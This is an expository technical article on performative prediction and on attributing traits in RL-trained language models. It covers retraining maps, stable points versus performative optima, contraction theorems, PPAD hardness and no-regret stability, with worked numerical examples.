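# Performative prediction and models that shape their own training data

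## The basic ideas of performative prediction and data attribution

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. In the standard example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. When the bank later retrains its model, its records contain defaults that its own interest rates helped cause. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect. If a navigation service reports that a road is empty, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call such a forecast self-negating.

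Data attribution, a separate field from performative prediction, traces a model's behaviour back to pieces of its training data. Both fields apply when a model helps produce the data it later learns from. Some language models now do this, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same mathematics to them as to bank lending.

### Origins

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act when someone speaks it, such as "I promise to do this by tomorrow" (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). The problem of performative prediction comes from economics, where Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change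 the economy it described.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied in 1954. A published election forecast can draw voters towards the leader (the bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who trails (the underdog effect). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument that some forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Let $\hat{y}$ be the published forecast and $R(\hat{y})$ the outcome that follows, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if $\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$. If $R$ is continuous, such a forecast must exist, because $R(\hat{y}) - \hat{y}$ is at least zero when $\hat{y}=0$ and at most zero when $\hat{y}=1$, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. Suppose a candidate receives 40 per cent of the vote when the forecast gives her nothing, and a further 0.2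 points for every point in the forecast. A forecast of 40 per cent then leads to a result of 48 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

Machine learning continued to assume a fixed source of data until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues released the first version of their paper. In their setting, unlike the economists', the forecaster is a model with a limited number of parameters that makes many predictions from individual records. Such a model usually makes some errors even at its best. The model that best fits the data it brings about may therefore still have a larger error than another model would have had on the data that model would have brought about. The theory therefore needs separate names for a model that best fits its own data and a model with the lowest error overall.

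### Definitions

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a model and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$. In the loan example, $z$ contains an applicant's financial record and the outcome of the loan. Ordinary learning theory assumes that every $z$ is drawn from a single distribution. Performative prediction replaces this distribution with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$, where $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. The map doesn't specify why the data depends on the model. The cause could be the effect of interest rates, or applicants who adjust their records to get a better prediction. The distribution depends only on $\theta$, so deploying the same model twice yields the same distribution, whatever happened in between.

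The usual assumption about this map is that similar models produce similar data. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ puts a number on it:

$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2 .$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the data distribution does not depend on the model, and ordinary learning theory applies.

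Two models can now play a part in a single loss, one that produced the data and one that has to fit them. The *decoupled risk*

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta')$$

is the expected loss of $\theta'$ on the data that $\theta$ produces. When both are the same model, the result is the *performative risk*,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta),$$

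which is the loss that the bank actually suffers after it puts $\theta$ to work.

The *retraining map* takes the deployed model to the model that best fits the resulting data:

$$G(\theta) = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta').$$

A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged,

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = G(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}),$$

and a *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk,

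$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathrm{PR}(\theta).$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, in which nothing one hears contradicts what one already believes. One can check whether a model is stable by collecting data under it, refitting, and seeing whether the refitted model does better on those data. No such check exists for the optimum, because one cannot tell from the current data how another model would perform on the data it would produce. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point depends on the shape of the loss and on how sensitive the data are to changes in the model.

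Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable point and an optimum with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$ and 0 otherwise, the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the loss is the squared error. Without feedback ($\varepsilon = 0$), the best choice is $\theta = \mu$. With feedback, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, the stable point is 0.25, with a performative risk of 0.1875, and the optimum is about 0.33, with a risk of about 0.1833. The forecast matches the coin's true bias at the stable point but overstates it at the optimum (0.33, where the true value is about 0.27). The optimum still has the lower loss because the stronger forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

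Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing the loss *learning* and *steering*. If $\varphi$ is the model now in use, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta) + \big(\mathrm{PR}(\theta) - \mathrm{DPR}(\varphi,\theta)\big).$$

Learning lowers the first term, the loss on present data, while steering lowers the bracketed term by shifting the data so that it is easier to predict. Retraining minimises only the first term, but the retrained model still shifts the data.

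A one-parameter example contains the whole loop with less algebra. Let the data $z$ be numbers with mean $1 + \varepsilon\theta$ and a spread that does not depend on $\theta$, and let the loss be $\ell(z;\theta) = \theta^2/2 - z\theta$. Then

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \tfrac12\theta'^2 - (1+\varepsilon\theta)\,\theta',$$

which is smallest where $\theta' = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$. Refitting therefore gives

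$$G(\theta) = 1 + \varepsilon\theta .$$

The 1 is the part of the data that does not depend on the model, an example of what Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls a stable signal. The strength of the feedback is $\varepsilon$. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, use a similar example, in which the data have mean $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$. With $\mu = 1$, the two losses differ only by $z^2/2$. That term does not depend on the model being fitted, so the refit is the same in both versions. The performative risks differ because the deployed model affects the term through the distribution of $z$.

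### Reinforcement learning on a model's own output

On-policy reinforcement learning of a language model runs a loop of this kind many times within one training job. In each round, the current model generates responses to a batch of prompts. Each response, or each longer episode of several actions, is called a *rollout*. A reward function scores every rollout. It may be a program that checks answers, a second model that imitates human preferences, or a classifier. The update then makes the rollouts that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, and the updated model generates the next round's rollouts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier rewarded responses according to their toxicity, and the updates came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps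 each new model close to the one that generated the data. The experimenters supplied the starting model, the prompts and the classifier, while the model in training generated all the responses.

### Data attribution on a fixed dataset

A *trait* of a model is a disposition, measured by how often some behaviour appears over a stated set of prompts. The *influence* of some training data on the trait is the change in that measurement when the data is removed or reweighted. The direct way to find it is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one item, training again on everything else, and comparing the new model with the original. Retraining for every item takes far too much compute, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought an approximation from robust statistics into machine learning.

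It works as follows. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ fixed data points, and give one point $z$ a small extra weight $w$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta(w)$ the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta(w)) = 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $w$ at $w=0$ gives the influence function,

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw}\Big|_{w=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta),$$

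where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient is the pull of the point $z$ on the parameters, and $H$ is the resistance of the whole dataset to that pull. Removing the point amounts to setting $w=-1/n$, so the parameters change by roughly $\tfrac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. For a measured property $f$ of the model, one takes the inner product of this change with $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$.

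We can check the influence-function approximation on a simple average. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2.5, a change of −1.5. With the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$, the gradient at the 10 is $4-10=-6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the approximation gives $-6/5=-1.2$. The error shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

Koh and Liang compared the approximation with actual retraining on a logistic regression model that classifies handwritten digits. For the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on a test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They caution that large neural networks have many equally good minima and that training usually stops before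 reaching any of them, so the estimates can be a poor guide to what retraining would do. They also restricted their calculations to pretrained models. Deleting a sequence from pretraining text leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which does not hold in reinforcement learning, where the model's own behavior shapes its later training data.

### Removing an item when later data depend on the model

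Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, were the first to study data attribution for online reinforcement learning. They focus on the difficulty that each record drives an update, and the updated model then collects different records. Suppose that in round 3 of 100 a language model writes a response that flatters the user, and the response earns a high reward. If we delete that response and train again, the model is slightly different after round 3, and so are the responses it writes in round 4. "The same training without this item" could therefore mean training on the later responses from the original run, or repeating the procedure with whatever responses the changed model writes.

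Gao and colleagues study the same structure in a statistical setting. They split the error of each refit into the sampling error of the current round and the error inherited from earlier rounds through $G$. To track the inherited error, they use the *distributional score*, $\nabla_\theta \log p(z;\theta)$, where $p(z;\theta)$ is the probability density of a data point $z$ under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The score measures how a small change in the deployed parameters changes the log-density of $z$. Deleting a rollout is a deliberate disturbance that also passes to later rounds through $G$.

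To state the two readings exactly, write $S_t$ for the rollouts of round $t$, sampled from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$, and $U$ for the training update, so that $\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, S_t)$. Deleting an item $z$ from round $k$ changes the next model to $\tilde\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, S_k \setminus \{z\})$. For every later round $t>k$ there are two candidates:

- The *frozen-data counterfactual* keeps the old rollouts: $\tilde\theta_{t+1} = U(\tilde\theta_t, S_t)$.
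- The *resampled counterfactual* draws new ones from the changed model: $\tilde\theta_{t+1} = U(\tilde\theta_t, \tilde S_t)$, with $\tilde S_t$ sampled from $\mathcal{D}(\tilde\theta_t)$.

In both cases, the influence of $z$ on a property $f$ is $f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$, where $\theta_T$ is the final model. If the data did not depend on the model, both cases would give the same influence, apart from sampling noise.

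The frozen version needs only the training logs, and anyone with the same logs and random seed can repeat it. But the later rollouts in those logs come from a model that did learn from $z$. If the flattering response led to fifty more like it in later rounds, the frozen replay trains on all fifty, so the flattery may come back almost in full and the deleted response gets hardly any credit. The resampled version counts those later responses as part of the deleted response's effect. This is closer to what people usually mean when they ask where a trait came from, but it requires fresh sampling for every question. It is also noisy, because two runs with nothing deleted end in different models. Detecting a difference therefore requires averaging over many runs, and for a single rollout among thousands the noise will probably hide the effect.

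Liu and colleagues use both counterfactuals. They define leave-one-out influence with the resampled one, deleting one item and replaying the rest of training "including the induced changes in future sampling". Their data-filtering method, RINSE, uses the frozen-data counterfactual, which takes less compute. It runs several rounds of ordinary training, scores the samples, discards those with the most harmful scores, and retrains from the start of those rounds on what remains of the same rollouts. They also distinguish an item's *optimization effect*, which runs through later parameter updates, from its *sampling effect*, which runs through the data that later models generate. A frozen replay includes only the optimization effect. Hu and colleagues avoid choosing between the counterfactuals by confining attribution to a single round, whose rollouts already exist when the updates begin. They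 warn that over many rounds, the error from ignoring the sampling effect may compound exponentially.

How much to delete is a separate decision. A *one-off removal* deletes data from a single round and lets training continue. A *persistent removal* deletes a source of data, or one component of the reward, from every round. In the flattery example, a one-off removal deletes one response but keeps the reward that favoured it, so the model can flatter again in round 4 and earn the same reward. Removing that component of the reward from every round tests the different claim that the trait comes from what the reward favours, regardless of which rollout showed it first.

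## Theorems on when retraining settles, and where

Each round of retraining fits the model to the current data, and deploying the new model changes the data again. The process settles if each change is smaller than the one before by at least a fixed proportion. The first theorem in the field gives conditions that guarantee this.

### The contraction theorem

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ and make two assumptions about the loss. The loss is *$\gamma$-strongly convex* if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. It is *$\beta$-smooth* in the data if moving a data point $z$ by one unit changes the gradient $\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta)$ by at most $\beta$. If both hold and $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining, $\theta_{t+1}=G(\theta_t)$, converges to a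 unique stable point from any starting model.

The proof compares two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and shows that refitting brings them closer together:

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \le \rho\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}.$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of it. Write $a=G(\theta)$ and $b=G(\theta')$ for the two refitted models. On the data that $\theta$ produces, $a$ has the lowest loss, so at $b$ the average gradient must point away from $a$. Strong convexity sets a minimum on how steep it is:

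$$(b-a)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\nabla\ell(z;b) \;\ge\; \gamma\lVert b-a\rVert^2 .$$

The model $b$ has the lowest loss on the data that $\theta'$ produces, so the average gradient at $b$ on that data is zero. The datasets that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ apart in earth mover's distance, and by smoothness, switching from one to the other changes the average gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. The average gradient at $b$ on the data from $\theta$ therefore has norm at most $\varepsilon\beta\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. Substituting this bound into the inequality above gives $\gamma\lVert b-a\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\beta\lVert b-a\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, and dividing by $\gamma\lVert b-a\rVert$ gives the result.

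A map that shrinks every distance by a factor $\rho<1$ is a *contraction*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the map leads there from anywhere:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert \le \rho^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert .$$

Optimisation theory calls this a linear rate, because each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

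In the one-parameter example from the previous section, the loss is $\theta^2/2-z\theta$ and the data have mean $1+\varepsilon\theta$. The gradient is $\theta-z$, so $\gamma=\beta=1$ and $\rho=\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ and a start at $\theta=0$, retraining gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125, 1.328 and so on towards the stable point $4/3$, or about 1.333. Each round of retraining divides the distance to the stable point by four.

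If a run starts at 10 instead, it goes to 3.5, then 1.875, and after five rounds it differs from the first run by less than 0.01. Under the conditions of the theorem, neither the starting model nor a disturbance to one early round affects where a long run ends, since the disturbed model is just another starting point. The stable point depends only on the loss and on how the data respond to the model.

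With a finite sample in each round, retraining does not settle exactly. Perdomo and colleagues show that for $\varepsilon<\gamma/2\beta$ the models still reach a small neighbourhood of the stable point and, with high probability, stay near it, although the number of samples their proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. In the example, if sampling adds independent noise of equal variance to every refit, about 94 per cent of the variance in the final model at $\varepsilon=0.25$ comes from the last round's sample. Individual data points still affect the final model, but nearly all of that effect comes from the last few rounds.

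### When a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the conditions can simply be dropped. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail however weak the feedback is. In their example, the loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ always equals $\varepsilon\theta$. Because the loss has no curvature in $\theta$, the best fit is at one end of the allowed range whenever $y$ is nonzero. If $\theta$ starts out positive, so does $y$, and the best fit is −1. That makes $y$ negative, so the next best fit is +1, and retraining alternates between the two forever. The model $\theta=0$ is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

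In one example without smoothness, the loss has a sharp kink, so a small change in the data can reverse its slope. For $\varepsilon=0.25$, retraining jumps between 2 and −2.

Even when the loss satisfies both conditions, retraining can fail to settle if the feedback is too strong. In the running example, at $\varepsilon=1$ the parameter rises by 1 every round and no stable point exists. At $\varepsilon=1.5$ there is a stable point at −2, but retraining moves away from it, upwards from any start above −2 and downwards from any start below. For example, a start at 0 leads to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, while a start at −3 leads to −3.5, −4.25 and so on.

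Feedback in practice usually levels off. If the data have mean $\tanh(2\theta)$ instead, the sensitivity is 2 (the slope of the curve at zero), and $\rho=2$. This loop has three stable points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. Retraining from 0.1 gives 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and ends near 0.96, while retraining from −0.1 ends near −0.96. If an early batch of data moves the model from −0.05 to 0.05, that batch determines the sign of the final result. The same nudge after the model has reached 0.9 has no lasting effect. Retraining converges here from every start even though $\rho>1$, so the condition $\rho<1$ is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

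The sensitivity condition also rules out sudden jumps in the data. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the data are always 0 if $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ and always 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining therefore moves any model with $\theta\ge\tfrac12$ to 0 and any other model to 1, so it alternates between 0 and 1 and no stable point exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, and where the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

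### The distance from the optimum

Even when retraining converges, it generally does not converge to the performative optimum. In the running example, the performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2-(1+\varepsilon\theta)\theta=\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)\theta^2-\theta ,$$

which at $\varepsilon=0.25$ is lowest at $\theta=2$. The risk there is −1, compared with about −0.89 at the stable point. (The risk can be negative because this loss leaves out the term $z^2/2$.) The slope of the risk shows why retraining stops early:

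$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\theta-(1+\varepsilon\theta)}_{\text{fit to present data}}\;\underbrace{-\;\varepsilon\theta}_{\text{change in the data}} .$$

Retraining brings the first part of the slope to zero but does not account for the second part, the steering effect, in which a larger $\theta$ raises the data and so lowers the loss further. At $\theta = 4/3$, the full slope, called the performative gradient, is still $-1/3$, and gradient descent on it leads to $\theta = 2$.

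The optimum can depend on parts of the loss that have no effect on retraining. The squared error $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ leads to the same retrained models, but its optimum is at the stable point, $4/3$, because when a model matches the mean of its own data, the only remaining error comes from the unavoidable spread of that data. Two developers with different losses could therefore see identical sequences of models and data even though only one ends at the optimum.

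Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the two points. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data, then for every stable point and every optimum

$$\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

To see why, let $d$ be the distance between the stable model and the optimum. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimum's loss at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$ higher than the stable model's. Deploying the optimum shifts the data, which can lower its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. After this shift, the optimum's loss must be no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data, so $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2\le L_z\varepsilon d$. In the running example with $\theta$ between 0 and 3, $L_z=3$ and the bound on $d$ is 1.5, while the true distance is about 0.67.

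The optimum can be hard to find even when the distance in parameters is small. The performative risk can be concave even when $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, so following its slope leads to the edge of the parameter range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the performative risk is instead strongly convex if $\varepsilon<\gamma/2\beta$ and $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$ is convex in $\theta$, the model that produces the data.

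The factor of two arises because the second derivative of the performative risk, $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$, counts the mixed derivative twice. When the derivatives exist, the curvature of this risk is the sum of three terms. The curvature in the fitted model is at least $\gamma$, the curvature in the model that produces the data is at least zero by assumption, and the doubled mixed derivative subtracts at most $2\varepsilon\beta$. The total is therefore at least $\gamma-2\varepsilon\beta$, and in the running example it is exactly $1-2\varepsilon$.

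| Feedback $\varepsilon$ | Stable point | Optimum | Retraining from $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.67 | swings around 0.8, closing in |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 2 | climbs to 1.33 |
| 0.75 | 4 | none (risk falls without limit) | climbs to 4 |
| 1 | none | none | climbs by 1 each round |
| 1.5 | −2 | none | climbs ever faster |

A negative $\varepsilon$ describes self-negating forecasts, such as those for traffic, and the sensitivity is then its absolute value. When $\varepsilon$ is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges although the performative risk has no minimum. It can converge to the worst model available. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.75$ and the data have mean $0.75\theta$, without the constant 1. Retraining then shrinks $\theta$ towards 0, but the performative risk is $-\theta^2/4$, which is highest at 0. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier work had already found cases in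 which the stable solution maximises the risk. A trait's persistence under retraining therefore does not imply that models with the trait have a lower performative risk than models without it.

### Small steps, neural networks and data with a memory

Developers rarely refit large models from scratch, and instead update them with small gradient steps, often on a few samples at a time. Perdomo and colleagues also analysed retraining with one gradient step per deployment, but for very small steps their proof covered only $\varepsilon<\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$, which is 0.5 in the running example. They asked whether convergence required this narrower range or whether the restriction came from their method of proof. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent that draws a fresh data point from the current model's distribution at every step. As Farina and Perdomo restate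 the result, this method converges whenever $\rho<1$, and the mean squared distance to the stable point falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps.

The wider range holds because the average gradient of a model on its own data, $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$, satisfies

$$(\theta-\theta')^\top\big(F(\theta)-F(\theta')\big)\ge(\gamma-\varepsilon\beta)\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2 .$$

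When the right-hand side is positive, small enough steps against $F$ bring any two models closer together, but they may do so slowly. In the running example, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the stable point by $1-\eta(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\eta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$ this factor is 0.9925, so halving the distance takes about 92 updates. After a training run of a few dozen updates, the result would still depend heavily on the starting model, even though the theorem applies.

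Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also distinguished *greedy* deployment, which releases the model after every update, from *lazy* deployment, which makes several updates between releases. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2023) proved related results for a wider family of stochastic methods, again for $\rho<1$. One of these results is that averaging the parameters over a run gives an approximately stable model.

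The convexity assumption fails for neural networks. For example, if a network predicts $uv$ by multiplying two weights, $u$ and $v$, its squared error is not convex in the weights, and the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same prediction. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. In the running example with $\theta=uv$ and squared error, the prediction still converges to $4/3$, although infinitely many pairs of weights produce it. Convergence of the predictions is what matters here, because a trait is defined by a model's outputs. The theorem still requires every refit to find the best available predictor, which training a large network does not guarantee.

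Li and Wai (2024) dropped the convexity assumption and used a weaker notion of stability, which requires only that a model's average gradient on its own data be zero. Such a model may be only a local minimum of the loss on those data, or even a saddle point. They showed that stochastic gradient descent with greedy deployment comes close to such models, with a remaining error that grows with the sensitivity of the data and the noise in the gradients. Of the results so far, this one has assumptions closest to the training of a language model. But there may be many such points, and the theorem doesn't identify which of them a run will approach, so the starting model and the early data can still matter.

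The distribution map also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the past persist. In the version that Farina and Perdomo describe, the data in round $t$ follow

$$\mathcal{D}_t=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t),$$

so that only a share $\alpha$ responds to the latest model. In the running example with $\alpha=0.5$ and a previous data mean of 0, retraining from 0 gives 0.5, 0.81, 1.01 and so on. The limit is still $4/3$, but each round removes only 37.5 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 75 per cent. Old data delay the loop without changing its end point, because the old data were themselves responses to earlier models.

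A permanent supply of outside data can affect both whether retraining settles and where. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds such a component, which no model influences. Suppose that the feedback in the running example is 1.5, so that retraining diverges. If half of every dataset now comes from an outside source with mean 1, the sensitivity halves, the combined mean becomes $1+0.75\theta$, and retraining converges to 4.

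### The limits of finding one stable model

All the convergence guarantees that reach a unique stable point need $\rho<1$. If the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, stable points still exist for any finite sensitivity. However, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete even when $\rho$ is barely above 1. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with arbitrary payoffs.

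The result holds even for the many-parameter version of the running example's loss, $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2-\theta^\top z$, with data that respond linearly to the parameters. With one parameter we can solve $\theta=1+\varepsilon\theta$ by hand, but the difficulty arises when many parameters affect one another's data and must stay within a bounded region. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the problem only by refitting on a chosen model's data needs exponentially many refits. This lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture about computational complexity.

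A strong enough penalty on large parameters increases $\gamma$ until $\rho$ falls below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the stable points one was looking for. In the running example at $\varepsilon=1.5$, the only stable point is −2. Adding $\tfrac12\theta^2$ to the loss changes the retraining map to $(1+1.5\theta)/2$, which is a contraction. Retraining now settles, but at +2 instead of −2.

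### Stability under any distribution map

Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by allowing a mixture of models in place of a single one. To use a mixture $q$, one draws a model at random from $q$ for each prediction, and the data then respond to the model drawn. The mixture is *stable to within $\delta$* if no single model would have a loss lower by more than $\delta$ on the pooled data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')+\delta .$$

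Farina and Perdomo connect this notion to online learning, where an algorithm chooses a model in each round and then receives a data point. The algorithm's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm has an average regret per round that falls to zero, even if an adversary picks each data point after seeing the model. Data drawn from a distribution map is a special case of this setting, so the guarantee still applies. They prove that after $T$ rounds of any deterministic no-regret algorithm with bounded losses, the uniform mixture of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ is stable to within the regret divided by $T$, on average over the random data. This holds however the data depends on the model, even if the dependence is discontinuous or arbitrarily strong.

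The proof takes only a few steps. Fix any rival model $\theta_\star$. The mixture's disadvantage against it is the average, over the rounds, of

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\theta_t)-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\theta_\star).$$

Both terms are expected losses on the data that $\theta_t$ produces. We can replace each with the loss at the observed data point $z_t$. The algorithm chose $\theta_t$ before $z_t$ appeared, so the errors from this replacement have expected value zero. The remaining term, the average difference in loss on the observed data, is at most the regret divided by $T$. We need no bound on sensitivity because we never compare the data produced by different models.

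Gradient descent on each new data point qualifies for convex losses with bounded gradients, and it gives a mixture whose instability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. Retraining qualifies for strongly convex losses if each refit uses all the data collected so far, not just the latest round. The mixture's instability then falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

In the example with a jump at one half, retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Starting from 1, retraining on all past data instead gives 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, which approaches one half. About half of the rounds produce zeros and the rest produce ones, so one half is also close to the best fit for the pooled data.

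The same proof works if each round's data depend on the whole history of models, as in the setting of Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, but the guarantee then applies to the sequence of models in the order in which they ran. The proof also extends to several learners that influence one another's data, such as competing navigation services. With no-regret learning, the number of learners does not matter, whereas an earlier result by Narang and colleagues (2023) required the square root of the sum of the learners' squared $\rho$ values to be below 1. Sixteen services with $\rho=0.25$ each would reach that limit.

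*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the follow-up paper by Farina and Perdomo (2026), shows that convexity matters by giving a simple nonconvex loss under which no mixture of models is stable. Let the model $\theta$ lie between 0 and 1, let the data $z$ always equal the deployed $\theta$, and let the loss be $1-(z-\theta)^2$, which is lower the further the model is from the data. Whatever mixture one deploys, either the model 0 or the model 1 would have a loss lower than the mixture's by at least 1/4 on the resulting data. The 2026 results remove the restriction on how data respond to models, but they do not extend automatically to neural networks, whose losses are nonconvex in the parameters.

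The follow-up is mainly about the number of deployments, since a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Its algorithm estimates the average gradient of each deployed model on that model's own data. Because the loss is convex, models on the uphill side cannot have a lower loss on those data than the deployed model, so the algorithm discards that side and deploys its next model from the remaining region. Once the region is small enough, the algorithm computes a weight for each deployed model without further deployments. For a model with $d$ parameters, the whole procedure takes about $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, up to logarithmic factors.

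Ignoring constants, the new algorithm needs about 70 deployments for ten parameters and $\delta=0.001$, while gradient descent on a general convex loss needs about a million. For a billion parameters and $\delta=0.01$, the new algorithm would need billions of deployments and gradient descent about ten thousand. The new algorithm therefore saves deployments for small models that need high accuracy. Farina and Perdomo prove that no algorithm can do much better than $d\log(1/\delta)$ in the worst case, but only for $\delta$ of at most about $1/d$.

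### What a stable mixture implies about the final model

A developer normally releases the last checkpoint of a run, but the no-regret guarantee covers the uniform mixture of all the checkpoints. In the example with the jump, the mixture becomes more and more stable, but no model in it is close to stable on its own. If the last checkpoint is exactly one half, deploying it alone produces only zeros. Its squared error is a quarter, and refitting moves it to 0, where the error on those data would be zero. The mixture is stable only because it also includes checkpoints just below one half, which produce ones.

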